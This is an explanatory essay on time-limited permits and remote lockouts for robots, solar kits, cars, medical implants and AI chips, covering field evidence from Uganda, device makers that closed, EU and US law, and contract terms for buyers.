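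A designer could require permits from several signers at once, but that would cause more wrongful stops. If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 has to renew daily with its owner, manufacturer and lender, and each renewal succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 30 robots stop wrongfully each day, compared with 10 if there were only one signer. A better design gives each lapse its own response. When the lender's permit runs out, the robot could finish its deliveries and wait at the depot. Only a lapse in the manufacturer's permit, which covers the model's safety, needs to restrict the robot on the street.

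Another option is the two-out-of-three rule suggested for chips, under which any two of three signers can renew permission. If the signers are the owner, the manufacturer and an independent inspection body, the owner can't keep a faulty fleet running alone, and the manufacturer can't stop a sound fleet on its own to sell a subscription. The owner and the inspection body can still renew permission if the manufacturer closes. The inspection body would need the skill to judge a navigation model, and somebody would have to pay for its work.

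The owner of a stopped robot needs to know whether the signer refused the renewal or something broke. The server should therefore answer a refused request with a signed message that gives the reason, the person responsible and a way to object. Without this message, the owner may find it hard to prove that anyone made a decision. A thief would gain nothing by blocking the message, because the permit would still run out.

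### A field experiment on locked loans

The best evidence on deliberate lockout comes from Uganda. Fenix International, the country's largest provider of home solar kits, offered reliable customers a second loan, in cash, when school fees were due. The solar kit served as security, and if the customer fell behind, Fenix turned the kit off remotely until payments resumed.

Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, measured what the lock added. In May 2019 they sent a text message to 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a loan. The researchers divided these customers at random into four groups:

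- The secured group received an offer of a loan with the lock.
- The unsecured group received an offer of the same loan without it.
- The surprise group received the secured offer, but customers who accepted learned afterwards that Fenix would not lock their kits.
- The control group received no offer.

The surprise group makes it possible to separate two effects of the lock. It may deter people who expect to default from taking the loan, and it may make those who do take it try harder to repay. The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings, with a deposit of 50,000 and 100 daily payments of 3,000, each less than a dollar.

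Of the customers the researchers could reach, 44% took the secured loan and 51% the unsecured one. After 200 days, 66% of secured borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 47% of unsecured borrowers. About two-thirds of the difference came from the lock causing borrowers to repay more. The rest came from differences in who accepted the loans, although that estimate is too imprecise to be sure of. All borrowers received the same payment reminders, so the lock did more than remind them to pay.

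*Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2024) reports that the lender's annual rate of return rose by 49 percentage points, up from 38 in the working paper. Fenix still lost money on the secured loans in the experiment, which were larger than usual and went to riskier customers. A lock improves repayment, but the lender still has to check who can afford the loan.

The median household with a secured loan had its kit locked, and so lost the electricity it supplied, for 50 of the first 200 days. Families chose some of those days, since each payment bought a day of light and they could skip days they didn't need. In the surveys, families offered secured loans reported no more financial shocks than the control group, and no more worry about coping with them.

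School enrolment rose from 88% to 91% among children whose households received any loan offer. There was no clear difference between secured and unsecured loans, so the gain came from the money rather than the lock. The lock may still have helped indirectly, because a lender that loses heavily on unsecured loans is unlikely to offer them.

Of 100 secured borrowers, about 47 would have repaid in full without a lock, and 34 did not do so even with one. The lock changed the result for the other 19 or so, while at least half of the 100 spent 50 days or more without the kit. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes one borrower, Harima, who had understood and agreed to the terms but still felt ashamed on nights when she had no light. Her provider could extend the grace period by only a few days.

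Gertler and colleagues also show in a mathematical model that a stronger lock can leave people worse off overall. A stronger lock makes more loans possible but destroys more value each time the lender uses it, so a partial lock may be best. For example, a solar company could turn off the television socket and leave one lamp working.

The experiment is weaker evidence about robots. All the customers had already repaid one loan, and a locked solar kit mainly affects the household that owes the money, whereas a robot that a lender stops on a pavement also affects people who owe nothing.

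### Cars that will not start

In the United States, some lenders to people with poor credit fit a *starter interrupter*, which can prevent the car from starting. CBS News' *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine* reports that about 2 million vehicles had one. Many drivers have to enter a new code from the dealer each month after paying, so each code is a permit valid for a month. Other devices work by revocation. According to Orrick's *Starter interrupters expose lenders to SCRA risks* (2014), a lender can trigger the lock by hand, or a program can trigger it after a missed payment.

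CBS News, citing The New York Times, reports that some borrowers complained that their cars shut off while idling or on the freeway. Manufacturers told the trade magazine Work Truck that the device does not shut off a running engine. Hudson (2009), in *Best Practices for the Use of Starter Interrupt Devices*, mentions a lawsuit from the late 1990s in which consumers made the same complaint against a Detroit-area dealer, but the parties settled quickly.

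Both accounts may be partly right. A device that blocks only the starter can't stop a running engine, but if the engine stalls at a junction, the driver can't restart it. Poor installation could also cause a fault that the manufacturer never saw in testing. Refusing the next start is a mild response for a stationary machine, but not for a car that may need to restart in traffic.

Lenders often supply emergency codes that bypass the lock. Orrick notes complaints that these codes can expire or not work. A short-lived code fails because it expires, like the permit it was meant to replace. A car could instead store a few emergency starts that need no code or network. If it allowed four a year, each lasting 24 hours, a borrower who never paid would gain four days of driving, or about 1% of the year.

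Auto Dealer Today, a trade magazine whose readers use these devices, defends them by comparing them with towing. Creditors usually disable cars in the early hours, when most borrowers are asleep. A mother with a sick child can get a disabled car working again with a phone call, but she can't do that with a towed car. This is a fair point if someone answers the phone in the early hours.

However, towing is expensive, which discourages lenders from doing it. A remote lock costs almost nothing to use, and CBS News describes lenders using one when a payment is a single day late. Similarly, in Uganda, Fenix physically repossessed fewer than 5% of the kits in default but routinely locked kits whose owners were behind on payments.

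Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late payment?* (2018) reports that the state laws restricting the practice at the time all required lenders to tell borrowers about the device. Most required 24 or 48 hours' notice before a lockout, and many provided for grace periods or emergency overrides. Colorado prohibited stopping a car when doing so would endanger its occupants, such as while it was moving. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, told Pew that many of her clients' payments fell due at a point in their pay cycle when they had little money left. Moving the due date by a week might have prevented some of those lockouts.

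Expiry also makes it harder to comply with a court order. Hudson counted fewer than ten reported lawsuits after the Detroit case, most of them about the "automatic stay", which makes creditors stop collecting debts once a borrower files for bankruptcy. A lender with a remote lock can comply by leaving the car alone, but a lender that uses monthly codes has to keep sending them, because the car stops working without a new one. Anyone who signs permits needs a procedure for such orders.

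### Devices whose makers left

A signer may also stop renewing because it has run out of money. The Argus II was an implant from Second Sight Medical that gave blind people a crude form of vision. Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds* reports that the company began phasing out the implant in 2019 and came close to collapse. More than 350 people had received one, and they could no longer get upgrades or repairs.

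Second Sight's implants didn't need renewed permission to run, so each could keep working until a part broke. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell's implant, after four years of use, beeped and powered down as she was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station. The account doesn't link the failure to the company's withdrawal, but it shows the risk of a sudden stop. If the implants had needed a monthly permit from Second Sight, all of them would have stopped within about a month of the last renewal. In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. At the least, it seems wrong to make such a device depend on the company's survival.

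Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, did depend on its maker, because its AI ran on cloud servers. After failing to secure a round of funding, the maker, Embodied, announced that it would close. According to HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*, most buyers would get no refund. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that some parents offered to pay much higher subscriptions, and others suggested releasing the technology or even buying the company.

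Embodied chose to release a program called OpenMoxie, which lets a computer in the owner's home take over the servers' basic work. According to AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort*, owners first had to install an urgent update over the internet, presumably while Embodied could still deliver it. A robot left switched off that month might have missed the update. The release notice, *OpenMoxie Release*, warned owners that there was no customer support and directed them to an online forum.

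Embodied's staff had to build this escape route while the company was failing, but the designer of an expiring device can build it before the first sale, when there is still money and time to test it.

### Escrow, final permits and local renewal

In an *escrow* arrangement, an independent agent holds something valuable and releases it under conditions the parties agreed on beforehand. Depositing the signing key, the obvious choice, is risky because once the agent releases it, anyone with a copy can sign permits for every robot, including stolen ones.

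It is safer to deposit a *final permit* for each robot, signed in advance and with no end date. At about 200 bytes each, permits for 10,000 robots take up 2 megabytes. Each permit works on only one robot, and the agent can withhold permits for robots that their owners have reported stolen. From the start, the robots' software has to accept permits with no end date. Solar kits already use something similar, the OpenPAYGO code that ends the payment scheme.

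Each time the company changes its trust anchor, it must deposit a new set of final permits, because the robots will reject those signed with the old key. It should also test a deposited permit on a spare control unit once a year.

A court may take weeks to appoint someone to run a bankrupt company, and robots with a three-day margin would have stopped by then. The agreement could therefore have the agent release 60-day permits once the service has been down for 48 hours, and final permits only after it has established that nobody will take over. A buyer of the company's assets may also acquire the signing key and could then charge owners for each renewal. The 60 days give the owners time to negotiate.

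With local renewal, the owner signs the permits. The company or the escrow agent sends each robot a signed message telling it to accept the owner's public key, and the owner then runs a small permit server. Unlike a final permit, this keeps some protection against theft, because a thief doesn't have the owner's key. An owner who loses the key and has no backup can't renew the permits, so the robot will stop working. A business with 500 robots could manage the server and key, but a family with one robot would probably need help.

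### When a final permit defeats the purpose

Whether a permanent permit makes sense depends on why the device had a limit. If the limit enforced a loan, its purpose ends with the debt, and the lender should send a permanent permit as soon as the last payment arrives. If the lender delays, an outage on its side could stop a device the customer has already paid off.

If the limit exists because the device becomes dangerous with age, a permanent permit removes the protection just when the owner needs it. Insulin in a pump still deteriorates after the pump's maker has closed. A delivery robot given a permanent permit in 2030 could still be using the same navigation model in 2045, with nobody left to correct its faults. Geer argued for a fixed lifetime for devices that nobody could repair, and a robot soon becomes unrepairable once its maker has closed.

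A permanent permit would also defeat export control on AI chips. A smuggler with a copy of a chip's final permit would never need another renewal, and no regulator could revoke it. For chips, a second authority that can take over signing renewals is a better safeguard than a permanent permit.

In cases between these, the designer can limit what the final permit allows. A delivery robot might run at walking pace on private land, where the owner can supervise it, but stay off public pavements unless an inspector signs a new permit each year. Permanent local operation is easier to defend for a small companion robot like Moxie, which can do little physical damage, although someone should still check its AI model's responses to a child.

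### What the law requires

European law is beginning to regulate how devices stop and how long makers must support them. It does not appear to impose a general duty to build devices that expire.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must deal with security flaws for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected time in use if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. At the time of purchase, the buyer must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Where technically feasible, the device must also show its user a notice when that date arrives.

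The end of support differs from expiry because the Act doesn't require the device to stop when support ends. These provisions don't guarantee that it will keep working, either. A manufacturer could build in a three-year limit and argue that three years is the expected time in use, which would shorten its duty to provide updates. The argument might fail, because the Act also requires manufacturers to consider reasonable user expectations, and few people expect an expensive robot to last only three years.

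A manufacturer that is closing, and so can no longer comply, must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. The provision sets no minimum number of days and doesn't require the manufacturer to release keys or final permits. It would have entitled Embodied's customers to notice of the closure, but wouldn't have required the company to provide OpenMoxie.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. A robot with a good stop button could satisfy both articles without a time limit. An expiring permit alone probably would not be enough,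 because the supervisor would have to wait for it to run out.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives critical infrastructure and employment as examples of the listed uses. A product type that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Adding an expiry mechanism to an existing product might count as such a change, so a manufacturer should take advice first.

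The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The rest of that Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Like the directive it replaces, it requires a control that can bring a machine safely to a complete stop. It also requires that a failed network connection not create a dangerous situation. A robot that stops on a crossing because a failed connection prevented its renewal could breach this requirement.

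In the United States, the clearest rules are the state laws on starter interrupters, which limit lockouts instead of requiring them. TechTwisted's *Emotional Support Robot Startup Shuts Down, Leaving $800 Moxie Devices Bricked* says the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has warned that makers who don't maintain software support for smart devices may be breaking consumer law. This account is second-hand, and a warning is weaker than a rule. There seems to be no general federal duty to publish an end date for support.

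| Law | Must a person be able to stop the device? | Must the device expire? | What it adds for owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not among its support duties | No | At least five years' support in most cases, a published end date, and notice before a maker closes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | A halt in a safe state |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | No | No danger from a lost connection |
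| US state laws on starter interrupters | No | No | Disclosure and, in most of these states, notice before a lockout |

### Terms a buyer should ask for

The law leaves many of these questions unanswered, so a buyer has to settle them in the contract. The figures below suit a robot that can always run for three days without renewal.

- The contract lists every reason for which the signer may withhold a permit. For anything except an immediate danger or a reported theft, the buyer gets at least ten working days' notice. The 24 or 48 hours in the car laws would not give a company time to hire replacements.
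- The buyer can appeal to somebody who did not make the original decision. If that takes five working days, the robots would stop before the answer came, so the signer must keep issuing short permits in the meantime, unless it has refused for safety reasons.
- Each device has a small number of emergency uses that work without a network, a phone call or a code that can expire. The buyer may test one every year without losing it. For a delivery robot, an emergency use might allow 30 minutes at walking pace, enough to clear a fire exit.
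- When the buyer makes the last payment, any limit that exists only to enforce payment ends within a day. If the buyer sells the robot, the right to renew passes to the new owner.
- An escrow agent holds the final permits or the messages that allow local renewal, and the contract states what the robot may do under them. The agent can act after 48 hours without the permit service and doesn't need the manufacturer's consent. The manufacturer pays the agent's fees several years in advance, since a company that is failing may stop paying them.
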